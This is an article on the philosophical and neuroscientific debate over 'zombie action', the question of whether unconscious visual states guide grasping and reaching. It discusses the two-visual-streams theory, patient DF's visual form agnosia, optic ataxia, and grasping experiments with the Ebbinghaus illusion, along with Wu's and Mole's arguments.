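# Zombie agency: whether what people report seeing is what guides their actions

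## What it means to act on vision one is not aware of

Some philosophers and neuroscientists use the term "zombie action" for an action guided directly by an unconscious visual state. The person acts accurately on visual information that is not part of what she consciously sees. Philosophers and vision scientists have argued since the 1990s about whether people do this at all and how much of ordinary behaviour works this way.

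When someone glances at a coffee cup and picks it up, her arm has to travel in a particular direction and for a particular distance, her wrist has to turn to suit the handle, and her fingers have to open to suit its width. These movements depend on visual information about the cup's position, size and orientation. She also sees the cup, and it is natural to assume that how it looks to her guides her hand. One reason this seems natural, according to Briscoe and Schwenkler's *Conscious Vision in Action* (2015), is that people see the distances of objects within about two metres with nearly metric accuracy, so conscious vision contains the sort of detail that a reach requires. Melvyn Goodale and David Milner, the neuroscientists whose theory prompted much of the debate, used the same example to make the opposite point in their 2004 book *Sight Unseen*. They wrote that the idea that one visual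 image both lets us recognise the cup and guides the hand that picks it up comes from an illusion.

Conscious vision may well be good enough to guide the hand, but whether it does is a separate question that requires some care with words to answer.

### Experience, report and guidance

The person's experience of the cup is what it is like for her to see it. A report is any deliberate indication of what she sees. She can say that the handle is on the left, press a button, or hold up finger and thumb to show how wide the cup looks. Holding up finger and thumb uses the same muscles as a grasp, so the difference between reporting and acting lies in whether she is showing a width or picking something up. The content of a visual state is whatever the state represents, for example that the handle is a certain width. Guidance is the use of that content to set or correct the course of an action.

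Experimenters can measure reports and movements, but they have to infer experience, usually from the reports. That inference can be wrong, because a person may leave out something she experienced if she paid it no attention or had no words for it. In *What reaching teaches*, the philosopher Andy Clark (2007) answers critics who raise this worry about the idea of zombie action. They suggest that an experience may guide the movement even though the person does not notice it or cannot report it.

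Ned Block distinguished two senses of "conscious". A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, and access conscious if its content is available for reasoning, speech and the rational control of action. Seeing a cup is ordinarily conscious in both senses, but philosophers still disagree about whether a state can be phenomenally conscious without being access conscious. In *Dislocation, Not Dissociation*, Benjamin Kozuch interprets the debate about vision and action as a debate about phenomenal consciousness. On that reading, an action is a zombie action only if the state guiding it has no experiential character at all, so a person's failure to mention the state is not enough.

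Clark ties phenomenal consciousness more closely to access. He counts content as conscious only when it is poised for direct use in the agent's rational action. If he is right, a visual state that steered the hand but could never enter into the person's reasoning would not be an experience. Kozuch replies with a dilemma. If "poised" means only that the person could use the content, many unnoticed experiences meet the condition, and Clark has not excluded them. If it means that she must actually use the content, Clark has assumed that phenomenal consciousness requires access, which is an open question. Kozuch also objects that Clark defends the condition by appealing to our concept of consciousness, although the dispute is about whether a certain experience exists. The dilemma seems sound. If it is, the lack of a report is evidence that the person had no experience, but not proof, and the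 strength of that evidence varies from case to case.

The term "guidance" also needs a narrower definition. Kozuch (2022), in *Conscious vision guides motor action—rarely*, adopts Milner and Goodale's division of motor control into planning, programming and online control. In planning, a person decides to pick up a cup of coffee, for example, and chooses a general type of grip. Programming sets the exact values, such as how far the fingers open for the handle and the precise direction of the hand. Online control adjusts the movement as it happens, for instance by slowing the lift so that the coffee does not spill.

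Clark and other defenders of zombie action readily grant conscious vision a part in planning. They deny that it usually does the programming or the online control. Briscoe and Schwenkler illustrate the difference with someone nailing together a birdhouse. To pick the hammer out from the other tools, and to tell its handle from its head, the builder has to recognise kinds of object. To close her hand on it she needs its size, shape, direction and distance. Damage to the one capacity produces different mistakes from damage to the other: a person might take hold of the wrong tool, or reach for the right one with the wrong grip. (What exactly makes a state's content count as guiding a movement remains in dispute.)

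### Two visual streams

The suggestion that recognising a cup and grasping it might use different visual information comes from anatomy. Most signals from the retina pass through a relay in the thalamus to the primary visual cortex, at the back of the brain. From there, one pathway, the ventral stream, runs to the temporal lobe, and another, the dorsal stream, runs to the parietal lobe.

In 1982 Leslie Ungerleider and Mortimer Mishkin proposed that the ventral stream identifies objects and the dorsal stream locates them, which became known as the "what" versus "where" division. Milner and Goodale (1998) describe the supporting evidence from monkeys in *The Visual Brain in Action*, a summary of their book of the same name. Damage to the lower temporal cortex impaired the animals' ability to tell objects apart by their visual features, but not their performance on a spatial task that involved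 a landmark. Damage to the rear of the parietal cortex had the opposite effect. Because both streams in this model contribute to a single conscious representation of the world that serves both thought and action, as Briscoe and Schwenkler point out, the model gives no reason to expect zombie action.

Milner and Goodale kept the anatomy of the two visual streams but revised the account of what each stream does. *One brain* (Goodale and Milner, 2006) describes what led them to this view. In 1990 Hideo Sakata's group in Japan reported that neurons at the front end of the monkey's dorsal stream were active when the animal grasped an object. Their activity depended on the object's shape and size, which should not matter in a pathway that only locates things. Goodale and Milner were meanwhile testing a brain-damaged patient, DF, who could post a card through a slot whose angle she could not report.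 They also knew of patients with the reverse problem, optic ataxia, which follows damage to the parietal lobe. Many of these patients can say where an object is and what it looks like but cannot turn the wrist or shape the hand to pick it up.

Goodale and Milner thought "what versus how" described these findings better, and they used it to reinterpret the older monkey results. They argue that monkeys with parietal damage fail the landmark task because they do not orient towards the landmark. Monkeys with temporal damage keep a good deal of useful vision. In one study, animals that had failed to learn a pattern discrimination in many weeks of training were still good at catching gnats in flight.

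In the resulting theory, the ventral stream provides vision for perception. It describes the lasting properties of objects and their places in the scene, and the brain can store these descriptions and use them for recognition, thought and planning. The dorsal stream provides vision for action. It works in real time, represents the target's position relative to the viewer, and keeps no visual memory. When someone reaches for a cup, the ventral stream lets her recognise it, take it by the handle and hold it lightly if it looks hot, while the dorsal stream supplies the measurements that guide the movement.

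Milner and Goodale also make a claim about awareness that one could reject while accepting the rest of their theory. They propose that a visual item reaches awareness only if the brain codes it in the abstract, object-based way the ventral stream does, and the circuits coding it are sufficiently more active than their neighbours. Some ventral processing therefore stays unconscious, for example when a picture appears very briefly. Dorsal processing stays unconscious however active it is, because it doesn't code items in this way. By 2008 they were writing that we can never experience the visual information that programs our movements.

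Zombie action depends on this last claim, but Kozuch notes that fewer researchers accept it than accept the division between perception and action. Someone could accept that division and still hold that both streams contribute to what we see. Milner and Goodale acknowledge many connections between the streams, and in 2006 they said that how the two work together was the big unanswered question for the future.

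### Experience-based control

Clark uses the term "experience-based control" for the common-sense view that all this threatens. The view, which Clark first stated in 2001 and Wayne Wu quotes in *The Case for Zombie Agency*, is that conscious vision presents the world in fine detail, that this detail makes it especially suited to guiding fine-tuned action, and that it typically does guide such action. Later debate has mostly concerned the last claim, which Kozuch restates with two conditions. Under his "typicality clause", the content of conscious vision is what usually guides visually based movement, and under his "directness clause", it does so directly.

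Directness needs a definition. One might require that no other mental state come between the visual state and the movement. That would exclude everything, because motor states always come between. Kozuch therefore relies on what philosophers call direction of fit. A visual state has the job of matching the world, while a motor state has the job of bringing the world into line with it. A visual state directly guides an action, on his criterion, if

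- it causally influences how the person carries out the action, and
- no further mental state of the world-matching kind mediates that influence.

The experience of the handle's width guides the grasp directly if it feeds straight into the motor command, and indirectly if it passes the width on to an unconscious visual state that then shapes the command. The information is the same in both cases, and the fingers open just as far.

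Conscious vision could therefore typically guide action without guiding it directly. This would happen if only ventral states were conscious and only dorsal states fed into movement, but conscious ventral information passed to the dorsal stream before most reaches. Kozuch examines this possibility in his 2022 article and concludes that conscious vision guides action only rarely. He allows that frequent indirect guidance could be enough to vindicate common sense. In his earlier article, however, he argued that if conscious vision could affect movement only through unconscious visual systems, it would play no larger part in our own movements than it does in DF's, which is hardly what people ordinarily believe.

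Briscoe and Schwenkler defend what they call the Control Thesis, which is weaker than experience-based control. They hold that the spatial content of conscious vision is sometimes used in motor programming, especially when an action is delicate, unfamiliar or difficult. They accept that unconscious visual information guides action in other cases. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how often conscious vision plays this role.

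### How much zombie action?

Wu separates three claims that differ in how much they cover:

- **The Minimal Thesis:** some of the visual states that directly control everyday bodily actions are unconscious.
- **The Strong Thesis:** most of them are.
- **The Total Thesis:** every mental state that controls everyday bodily actions, visual or not, is unconscious.

The restriction to everyday actions excludes cases such as sleepwalking. Wu also requires that the states belong to the person, so unconscious activity somewhere in the brain is not enough.

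The Minimal Thesis is compatible with experience-based control, which is a claim about what typically happens and so allows exceptions, but the Strong Thesis contradicts it. Kozuch treats the hypothesis of zombie action as, for practical purposes, the denial of experience-based control, which fits only the Strong Thesis.

In their two-stream theory, Goodale and Milner deny that the visual system that gives us experience also guides our movements. Wu calls the claim they reject the Same System Thesis, and he observes that it is trivially true on one reading, since the visual system as a whole does both jobs. He thinks the Same Representation Thesis better captures what they reject. This is the thesis that the type of visual representation that serves thought and awareness also directly controls action. The two theses are not equivalent, because a single system could produce several types of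 representation.

Christopher Mole, a philosopher who opposes zombie action, thought it followed from denying the Same System Thesis, and he defended common sense by affirming that thesis. Wu argues that this does not help. If one system produced both experience and movement, but the experience was a by-product with no effect of its own, consciousness would contribute nothing to the movement even though Mole's thesis was true.

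Denying the thesis also shows less than one might expect. If one system produces experience and another guides the hand, then plausibly some of the states that guide the hand are unconscious, as the Minimal Thesis claims. Establishing the Strong Thesis also requires knowing how often conscious states take part. The separateness of the systems doesn't settle this, because they could still exchange information. The system responsible for experience might, for example, send the width of the handle to the other system before every reach. Wu cites anatomical connections between the streams that make some exchange likely, and work by Thomas Schenk and Robert McIntosh suggesting that the ventral stream influences action directly.

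The word "directly" in Wu's theses creates a complication. Suppose conscious information can reach the hand only through unconscious visual states. By Kozuch's criterion, its influence is then always indirect, so the Strong Thesis is true even if conscious vision informs every movement we make. But that version of the thesis would be much less startling. It would also require evidence that conscious information has to take this route, which the existence of two systems alone does not provide.

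### The zombie within and the philosophical zombie

The word "zombie" entered this debate from philosophy of mind, and its meaning changed. In *On the zombie within*, Koch and Crick (2001) claim there is credible evidence that the primate brain has sensorimotor systems that function without consciousness. By "unconscious" they mean any neuronal activity that does not give rise to conscious sensation, thought or memory. This is broader than Wu's notion because it includes activity that nobody would count as the person seeing anything.

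Christof Koch and Francis Crick borrowed the philosophers' term "zombie" for rapid, stereotyped sensorimotor behaviours, which Koch compares to reflexes of the cortex. He explains this in a chapter of his 2004 book *The Quest for Consciousness*, reprinted in the Caltech magazine Engineering & Science. When someone reaches for a glass of water, for example, the arm and hand need visual input, but activity in a different system is responsible for seeing the glass. Koch thinks these zombie systems operate only in the here and now, and that a slower, conscious system must take over if a person has to wait between seeing something and acting on it.

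Koch also includes driving to work on autopilot, tying one's shoelaces and greeting colleagues in the hall. These examples are more doubtful. An absent-minded driver pays little attention to the road, but she may still have visual experience of it. Briscoe and Schwenkler insist that people perform routine actions inattentively rather than blindly. An action is a zombie action only if the visual state guiding it is unconscious, and being habitual is not enough to show this.

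A philosophical zombie, by contrast, is an imaginary being that is physically and behaviourally like a human but has no experience at all. David Chalmers made the idea famous in 1996 when he argued that consciousness does not follow from the physical laws of the universe. A magazine article from Caltech describes a zombie that gets dressed, goes to work and names its favourite band over lunch, but has no experience of tasting its sandwich.

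Ordinary people who perform zombie actions have plenty of experience while acting. Someone reaching for a cup may see its colour and feel herself trying to pick it up, even if the visual state that sets her grip is unconscious. In *Conscious Action/Zombie Action*, Joshua Shepherd argues that this experience of trying plays a major causal role in controlling action. He also argues that conscious vision sometimes plays an important causal role, and so rejects the strong versions of zombie action.

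The kinds of evidence differ as well. Experiments on reaching and grasping can bear on whether people perform zombie actions, but they cannot show whether a philosophical zombie is possible. The two ideas do meet in the Total Thesis. If unconscious states did all the controlling of everyday action, a being without experience would lack nothing that such action requires, and Wu accordingly says that philosophical zombies would be agents. (What to make of such a being's own reports is another matter.)

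### The dissociation argument

One could argue for zombie action from the brain, by showing that the areas that produce conscious vision are not the ones that feed into movement. Kozuch prefers this route. Most of the debate, however, has turned on dissociations, in which a person's behaviour uses information that her own reports lack or contradict. The argument from a dissociation runs roughly as follows:

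1. A person's movement fits a particular value of some visible property, such as the width of a block, and she could have obtained that value only through vision.
2. So a visual state of hers that represents the property as having that value guides the movement.
3. When an experimenter asks her about the same property, she cannot say, or she gives an incompatible answer.
4. So her conscious vision does not represent the property as having that value.
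5. So the visual state that guides the movement is not conscious.

If the argument succeeds, it establishes the Minimal Thesis for the action in question. Clark thinks the best explanation of many such cases taken together, in patients with brain damage and in healthy people looking at illusions, is that conscious vision does not supply the information that controls most of our everyday movements.

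## Patient DF: posting a card through a slot she cannot describe

The best-known dissociation between acting and reporting comes from the patient DF. In 1988, when she was 34, carbon monoxide from a badly vented water heater overcame her in the shower. She survived, but lack of oxygen damaged her brain. When she came out of her coma, she could not recognise common objects by sight, or even her husband and friends. After some early improvement, she was left with what *The Two Visual Systems Hypothesis* (Whitwell, Milner and Goodale, 2014) describes as visual form agnosia, an inability to identify things by their shape.

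DF cannot identify the simplest geometric figures, or tell a square block from a rectangular one with the same surface area. But her visual acuity is normal, and she still sees colours and textures fairly well. In the first report on her, *Perception and action in 'visual form agnosia'* (1991), Milner, Perrett and colleagues wrote that her intelligence and her ability to recognise objects by touch had also largely survived.

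### Matching the slot and posting the card

Milner and colleagues set up an upright disc with a large slot in it and turned it to random angles. When DF tried to describe the slot's orientation, or indicate it in some other way, her answers bore little or no relation to the angle. They then asked her to put her hand, or a card she was holding, through the slot from an arm's length away, which she did easily. Video recordings showed her hand turning in the right direction as soon as it left the starting position, so she was not finding the angle by feeling for the edges.

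A second study by Goodale, Milner and colleagues the same year made it less likely that DF saw the angle but lacked a good way of expressing it. They gave her a plaque to hold and asked her to turn it to the angle of the slot while keeping her arm still. She could not do this, but she posted the same plaque through the slot accurately, which required turning it to the same angle.

Himmelbach and colleagues later compared her posting results with those of 20 new controls of her age and found a small but significant deficit. A harder task, described in *How do the two visual streams interact with each other?* (Milner, 2017), gives a better idea of the information she uses. She had to post a T-shaped object through a T-shaped opening whose main axis leaned 30 or 60 degrees to either side of the vertical. She inserted it smoothly on about half of the trials. On the others she was almost always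 wrong by about 90 degrees, as one would expect if she lined the object up with one bar of the T but could not tell which bar it was. When she reached for a cross, which has no main axis, her average wrist posture was the same whatever the cross's orientation. Milner suggests that without help from the ventral stream, only one dominant line at a time can control the turn of the wrist.

### Grasping blocks

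Goodale and colleagues found the same contrast with the widths of objects. They used blocks that differed in width and length but had the same surface area, texture, weight and colour. When a healthy person reaches for such a block, her finger and thumb open wider than the block, then start to close about three quarters of the way there. The largest gap between them is greater for wider blocks, so researchers use it to measure the width the hand is preparing for. DF's largest gap grew with the width of the block. But when the experimenters asked her to show the width with her finger and thumb, the gap was unrelated to the block's width and varied a great deal from trial to trial.

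Whitwell and colleagues reanalysed the studies that had used these blocks, calculating how steeply the gap rose with the width in each task. When DF was showing the width, the slope was essentially zero, whereas the controls' estimates were almost perfect. When she was grasping, the gap rose with the width, though significantly less steeply than in the controls. The difference between her two slopes lay well outside the control range. Her grasping is therefore not fully normal, but it reflects the width far better than her reports do.

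With her eyes closed, DF can hold her finger and thumb a stated distance apart, such as 5 cm, as accurately as the controls can, so poor control of her fingers does not explain her poor estimates.

DF does fail at some tasks that closely resemble grasping. If an experimenter shows her a block, takes it away and two seconds later asks her to reach as though it were still there, her grip does not vary with the block's width. Healthy people's grip still does after thirty seconds. DF has no general trouble with pretending, since she opens her hand wider for an imaginary orange than for an imaginary strawberry. Whitwell and colleagues infer that a pretended grasp relies on a memory of how the object looked, and that DF has no such memory because she never perceived the block's width.

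### Optic ataxia as the reverse pattern

DF might grasp objects better than she reports their shapes simply because grasping requires less from vision. Her damaged vision could then be good enough for grasping but not for reporting, even if both use the same visual information. A patient who could report objects' shapes but not grasp the objects would count against this explanation, because the same reasoning would make grasping the harder task.

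Optic ataxia appeared to supply such patients. Bálint coined the term after studying a man with extensive damage to both parietal lobes, whose case *Optic ataxia as a model* retells. The man reached inaccurately for objects with his right arm but accurately with his left, so he must have had the visual information he needed. He could also touch named parts of his own body with his right hand, so the arm itself worked. Bálint concluded that the fault lay in using vision to direct the arm.

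The closest comparison with DF is RV, a patient who had damage to both parietal lobes. Goodale and colleagues gave both women flat, irregular, pebble-like shapes that a person can hold securely only at certain points on the edge. DF could not tell the shapes apart but placed her finger and thumb at stable points. RV could easily tell them apart but placed her fingers badly, and the shapes often slipped from her grasp. Neuropsychologists call opposite patterns like these a double dissociation, and Goodale and Milner took this one as evidence that perception and the control of action depend on different streams.

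Delay also affects the two conditions in opposite ways. *Posterior cortical atrophy* reports that several groups have found that patients with optic ataxia point more accurately if they have to wait before moving. DF's pointing errors are similar to those of controls when she responds immediately, but they are three times as large after ten seconds.

Rossetti and colleagues nevertheless doubted that optic ataxia is the mirror image of DF's condition. They suggested that the dorsal stream may help to control movement only when the target is away from the centre of gaze. Sheth and Young (2016), in *Two Visual Pathways in Primates Based on Sampling of Space*, review the evidence for this. Almost all studies of optic ataxia find that patients do relatively well with things they look at directly, and that their reaching errors become larger and more frequent further out, where their perception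 also suffers. DF's successes, however, all involved objects that she was free to look at. If patients with optic ataxia can also act on such objects, they do not provide the required contrast with her. Whitwell and colleagues reply that some of these patients have trouble in central vision too, and RV's failure to grip the pebble shapes fits that reply. The double dissociation may well hold between DF and RV, but it is not safe to extend it to optic ataxia in general.

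### Damage to DF's own dorsal stream

Brain scans have complicated the comparison. An early detailed scan by James and colleagues showed a small lesion in DF's left parietal lobe, and Bridge and colleagues later found abnormally thin cortex at the back of both parietal lobes. Hesse, Ball and Schenk therefore tested whether DF herself has optic ataxia (*Pointing in Visual Periphery*, 2014).

DF and nine healthy women of about her age pointed at red dots on a touch screen. The dots appeared 6.2, 12.3 or 18.4 degrees from the centre and vanished as soon as the finger left its start button. In one condition the women could look at the dot, and in another they had to keep their eyes on a central cross. When DF was free to look, she was as accurate as the controls except with her right hand at the furthest dots on the right, where part of her visual field is missing. When she had to look at the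 cross, she pointed much too close to the centre. She was significantly worse than the controls at 12.3 and 18.4 degrees, with both hands and on both sides, but mostly as accurate as they were with the nearest dots.

Patients with damage to both parietal lobes typically make errors of this kind, and Hesse and colleagues think this is a problem for defenders of the two-stream theory. If the defenders accept that DF's dorsal stream is impaired, they can no longer explain her accurate movements by saying it is intact. If they deny that such errors are a sign of dorsal damage, optic ataxia is no longer evidence for what the dorsal stream does. Hesse and colleagues admit that ventral damage might have caused the errors, though nobody has described errors like these without dorsal damage. They suggest that DF normally uses the direction of her gaze to guide her pointing, which doesn't help when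 she has to look away from the target.

Whitwell and colleagues accept that DF has dorsal damage and report that it has grown since the first scan. They argue that it affects an area needed for reaching into the periphery, while a different area, further forward in the parietal lobe, is strongly active when she grasps something. Evidence from another patient with optic ataxia, MH, gives some support to this division between reaching and grasping. He opens his hand inaccurately when he has to reach for an object on his affected side, but accurately when the object is close enough to grasp without reaching.

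This answer seems adequate for grasping, since one dorsal area can work well when another is damaged. DF could also use her gaze direction to locate a block, but not to gauge its width, so Hesse and colleagues' explanation of her pointing does not extend to her grip. It is less clear how to interpret her pointing at things she can look at. Hesse and colleagues observe that her errors in the periphery are as severe as those of most well-documented patients with optic ataxia.

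DF's accurate grip would still need explaining if the dorsal stream turned out to have little to do with it. Whitwell and colleagues cite another patient, JS, who was also much better at grasping objects than at judging their form after a stroke damaged the ventral stream on both sides.

### Does DF rely on touch?

In *No dissociation between perception and action in patient DF*, Schenk (2012) proposed that DF's grasps differ from her estimates because she feels a block's width when she picks it up, but not when she only shows the width with her fingers. He had DF look at an object's reflection in a mirror and reach behind the mirror to the place where the object appeared to be. Her grip varied normally with the width of the object she saw when a real object stood there, but did not vary with it at all when her fingers closed on air. Schenk concluded that DF's vision of form is too poor to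 set her grip by itself, and that she compensates by using what she feels at the end of each grasp.

If Schenk is right, there is a problem with the first step of the dissociation argument, which requires that DF could have got the width only through vision. But she still needs some visual information about the block in front of her, because feeling one block does not tell her how wide the next one will be. In *Reframing the action and perception dissociation in DF*, Whitwell and Buckingham therefore describe Schenk as proposing that touch calibrates visual cues.

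Goodale's group explained the result differently. They argued that closing one's fingers on an object that is not there is pretending to grasp it, and that DF cannot pretend to grasp a block whose width she does not perceive. Healthy people's grip also changes in this condition, increasing more steeply with the object's width than in ordinary grasping, much as it does when they show a width with their fingers. Whitwell, Ganel and colleagues (2015), in *Real-time vision, tactile cues, and visual form agnosia*, likewise found that grasps come to resemble pantomime when people cannot feel the object.

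The group then ran an experiment that could distinguish between the two explanations. They put an object behind the mirror on every trial and kept its width constant while varying the width of the reflected object. DF always touched something, but she could not learn from touch whether her grip had suited the object she saw. On Schenk's account, her grip should no longer have varied with the visible width, but it still did. In another test, they let DF pick up the block immediately after each attempt to show its width. She could now feel the correct width every time, but her estimates remained as bad as before.

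These results are strong evidence against Schenk's explanation, but the alternative must also assume that the dorsal system stays engaged only if the hand touches something at the end of the movement. MacNeil and Enns (2024), in *The “What” and “How” of Pantomime Actions*, mention some independent support for this. In an older experiment, DF reached for an imaginary copy of a block just beside the real one, and her fingers often touched the table. Whitwell and colleagues reanalysed those trials and found that her grip followed the block's width about as well as the controls' natural grasps did.

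Schenk had earlier given a different reason to doubt that the important contrast is between action and perception. He found that DF does well in both action and perception tasks when she needs to know where something is relative to her hand, and badly in both when she needs to know how an object's parts relate to one another. A grasp might need only the first kind of information if finger and thumb each head for an edge of the block. DF would then be using the positions of the two edges without representing the distance between them.

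### Naming a shape while reaching for it

DF reports an object's shape more accurately when she is about to grasp it. In *Concurrent visuomotor behaviour improves form discrimination in a patient*, Schenk and Milner showed her either a square 6.5 cm wide or a rectangle 7.27 cm wide with the same area, and asked her which it was. When she only looked, she was right about half of the time, no better than guessing. She then called out the shape while reaching for the object with her right hand. Glasses with electronic shutters blocked her view once her hand moved. On half of the trials a motor pulled the object away before she could touch it, and Schenk and Milner counted only those trials. Five healthy women made no mistakes in any version of the task.

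DF might have noticed how far her own hand was opening and inferred the shape from that. To rule this out, the experimenters asked her to name the shape before she began to move, and she did just as well. She might also have had access to a copy of the command her brain was preparing for the hand. Schenk and Milner tested this indirectly by calculating how often she would have been right if she had judged the shape from the largest opening of her hand on each trial, using the best possible cut-off between the square and the rectangle.

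| What DF did | Shapes named correctly | Expected from her grip |
|---|---|---|
| Only looked | 49.2% | no grasp |
| Named the shape while reaching | 75% | 62% |
| Named it, then reached with the right hand | 78% | 60% |
| Named it, then reached with the left hand | 71% | 58% |

Her answers were thus more accurate than her grip. With her left hand, she opened her grip almost equally wide, on average, for the square and the rectangle, although she usually named the shape correctly. She did no better than chance when she pointed at the object instead of grasping it, or when the two shapes had the same width. Movement alone was therefore not enough to help her, and preparing a grasp seems to have given her information about width. Schenk and Milner think this information came from the dorsal stream, either directly or through surviving parts of the ventral stream. They add that DF may have become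 better at telling the shapes apart by using cues she could not identify, without perceiving the shapes any better.

Mole thinks the improvement reflects a change in DF's visual experience. She could not yet feel her hand opening when she named the shape, and he finds it hard to see what the difference could be if it was not visual. On his reading, DF may see the width of a block while she is preparing to grasp it, but not when she merely looks at it. If so, her inability to report the width when merely looking is poor evidence about what she experiences as she grasps.

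Wu objects that Mole has overlooked other kinds of experience. Benjamin Libet found that people can feel that they are moving just before they move. That experience might involve motor imagery, in which a person imagines the movement as she prepares it. Or it might come from corollary discharge, a copy of the motor command that the brain uses to monitor the movement. In either case, DF would be telling the shapes apart by how the coming grasp feels, not by how the block looks.

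Schenk and Milner's figures count against the second of Wu's suggestions. Random variation in the muscles could make DF's grip a less reliable guide to the shape than the command behind it. But it should not remove the average difference between her grips for the two shapes, and with the left hand there was almost none. Motor imagery is harder to rule out, because she might imagine a better-fitting grasp than the one she makes. If Schenk and Milner are right that she may have used cues she was not aware of, perhaps no experience changed. Mole argues by elimination, so his conclusion does not follow while these possibilities remain.

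The experiment still weakens the usual description of DF. Her reports are at chance when she is not preparing to grasp, but when she was about to pick up the square or the rectangle, they carried more information about its width than her hand did.

### What guides DF's hand

Wu uses DF's grasping to support his Minimal Thesis. He argues that as she reaches, a visual state that represents the block as having a definite width controls her grip. Her conscious vision presents the block as coloured and textured but without any definite width. If the state that controls her grip were conscious, the block would look to her as if it both had and lacked a definite width. Presumably it does not look like that, so the controlling state is unconscious.

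The experiments support the claim about control well. DF's hand begins to turn and open before it touches anything, and her grip still varies with the width she is looking at when touch gives her no information about it. So she gets the information through vision, and uses it to program the movement as well as to make any later corrections. The information is more limited than the word "shape" suggests. She may turn her wrist using the direction of a single dominant line, and open her fingers using the width of the block or the positions of two edges. If she uses only the edge positions for her grip, Wu would have to restate his argument in terms of them.

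Wu's claim about how the block looks to DF has weaker support. He admits that this gap in her experience is hard to describe, and he bases his description on the fact that she can only guess when asked about size. Whether her grasp is a zombie action therefore depends on how much her failure to report the block's width reveals about her experience as her fingers open to fit it.

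## Grasping a disc whose size looks wrong

DF can say almost nothing about the width of a block, so it is hard to know how the block looks to her. Healthy people looking at a size illusion can say that one disc looks bigger than another, or show how big it looks by holding their finger and thumb apart. If they open their hand to fit a different size when they pick up the disc, their reports conflict with their actions rather than just being incomplete.

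### The Ebbinghaus illusion

In the Ebbinghaus illusion, also called the Titchener circles illusion, two equal circles sit side by side, one surrounded by small circles and the other by large ones. The one among the small circles usually looks larger. If someone gradually enlarges the other one, the two eventually look equal, although they no longer are. The usual explanation is contrast with the surrounding circles. Another proposal is that the visual system treats the small circles as further away, and so treats the circle among them as further away and therefore bigger.

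Aglioti, DeSouza and Goodale (1995), in *Size-contrast illusions deceive the eye but not the hand*, made a version of the illusion that people could pick up. They put thin plastic discs, like poker chips, in the middle of the printed rings. On some trials the discs were the same size but looked different, and on others they differed in size but looked the same. Fourteen people picked up the left or the right disc depending on whether the two looked the same size, so each choice was also a report of what they saw. The experimenters recorded the maximum grip aperture, the largest gap between finger and thumb during the reach.

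The participants' choices showed that they saw the illusion throughout, but their grip depended largely on the disc's true size. Aglioti and colleagues concluded that the visual processes that calibrate skilled actions are separate from those behind conscious perception.

However, the illusion did affect the hand somewhat. People opened their grip 1.6 mm wider for a disc among small circles than for the same disc among large ones. Briscoe and Schwenkler give the effect on perception as 2.5 mm. They complain that philosophers sometimes describe this experiment as if the grip had been perfectly accurate.

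### Reaching in the dark

Haffenden and Goodale, in *The Effect of Pictorial Illusion on Prehension and Perception* (1998), identified two weaknesses in the experiment. First, participants could see their hand and the disc as they reached, so they might have corrected their grip by comparing the two. An earlier study had found that people can adjust their grip about 320 milliseconds after an object changes size, and the grip typically reaches its maximum about 420 milliseconds into the movement. Second, participants only judged the discs "same" or "different", which gave no size in millimetres to compare with the grip.

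They therefore ran a new version with 18 people, who stood looking down at two discs between 27 and 32 mm wide. In the grasping task, a light came on and participants decided whether the discs looked the same size, which determined which disc they reached for. The light went out as soon as their finger and thumb left the start button, so they moved in the dark and any visual information that set their grip came from before the movement.

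In the estimation task, the light stayed on for one second, which was about as long as people looked in the grasping task. The participant then reported the chosen disc's width by holding her finger and thumb that far apart, again in the dark. Once the experimenters had recorded her report, she picked up the disc, so that she got as much information from touch as in the grasping task.

During practice, Haffenden and Goodale found for each person a pair of discs that looked the same size against the illusion background. On average, the disc among the large circles had to be 2.44 mm wider than the other. They used these pairs on some trials, and on others they used two identical discs, which looked different in size.

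| Discs shown with the illusion | Maximum grip aperture | Finger-and-thumb estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Different sizes that looked equal | 2.11 mm greater for the larger disc | Virtually the same for both |
| Equal sizes that looked different | No significant difference | Significantly greater for the disc among small circles |

People's size estimates followed how big the discs looked, while their grip seemed to follow how big the discs actually were. They were often surprised by a disc's size when they picked it up, but the illusion did not fade over two hours of testing.

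The result was less clear when both discs were the larger size, because the grip was somewhat wider for the one among small circles. This difference would have been statistically significant on its own, but it did not meet the stricter threshold that Haffenden and Goodale used because they had made many comparisons. They accepted that perception may have a small influence on the grip.

### Wu's argument by contradiction

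Wu uses the trials with equal discs to argue that the visual state guiding the hand is unconscious. He considers the moment when the participant starts to reach:

1. The visual state controlling the reach represents the disc as having a certain size, *x*.
2. The conscious visual state behind her report represents the disc as having a different size, *y*.
3. Suppose that the state controlling the reach is conscious too.
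4. Then she has one conscious visual state that represents the disc as size *x* and another that represents it as size *y*.
5. So she consciously represents the disc as both *x* and *y*.
6. If someone consciously represents a thing visually as having two properties, it looks to her as if it has both.
7. So the disc looks both size *x* and size *y*.
8. But it does not look that way.
9. So the state controlling the reach is not conscious.

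Suppose a disc is 30 mm wide and the hand prepares for 30 mm, but the disc looks 31 mm wide when surrounded by small circles. If the state that prepares the hand were conscious, the disc would look both 30 mm and 31 mm wide.

Wu bases the first premise on the finding that grip did not differ significantly between the two rings. He infers that the state controlling the grip represented the same size each time. His argument requires only that this size stayed constant, not that it was correct.

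He supports the second premise with a smaller argument of the same kind. If the disc had always looked size *x*, people's estimates of its size should have stayed constant. But their estimates were larger when the disc was among small circles and smaller when it was among large ones, so on at least some trials it must have looked a size other than *x*.

The step from 4 to 5 relies on the idea, accepted by many philosophers, that a psychologically normal person's conscious states at any one time form a single overall experience. Wu allows that the sixth step may need a further condition about attention. If the argument succeeds, it establishes the Minimal Thesis for this action.

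The first premise is weaker than it looks, because failing to find a significant difference among 18 people is poor evidence that there was none, particularly when one of the two comparisons came close to significance.

### The timing of the two tasks

Mole objected in 2009 that the grasps and the estimates happened at different times, so the disc may have looked one size when people estimated it and another when they were about to pick it up. Wu replies that the displays and viewing conditions were the same in both tasks, and that people presumably attended to the disc's size in both. Psychologists routinely match conditions this way to compare tasks done at different times.

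The way participants chose a disc further supports this reply. They chose according to whether the two discs looked equal, so every grasping trial also included a report of the illusion from the same moment. But that report shows only whether the two discs looked equal, not how wide the target looked.

Wu suggests that measuring the estimate and the grip on the same trial might have been better. But the participant would then have to remember the disc while she made her estimate. On Goodale and Milner's theory, a grasp made from memory relies on the perceptual system, so they would expect the illusion to affect it.

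### Could the disc look two sizes at once?

In *Embodied Demonstratives* (2013), Mole accepts the first seven steps and rejects the eighth. He thinks the disc may well look two sizes without the person realising it.

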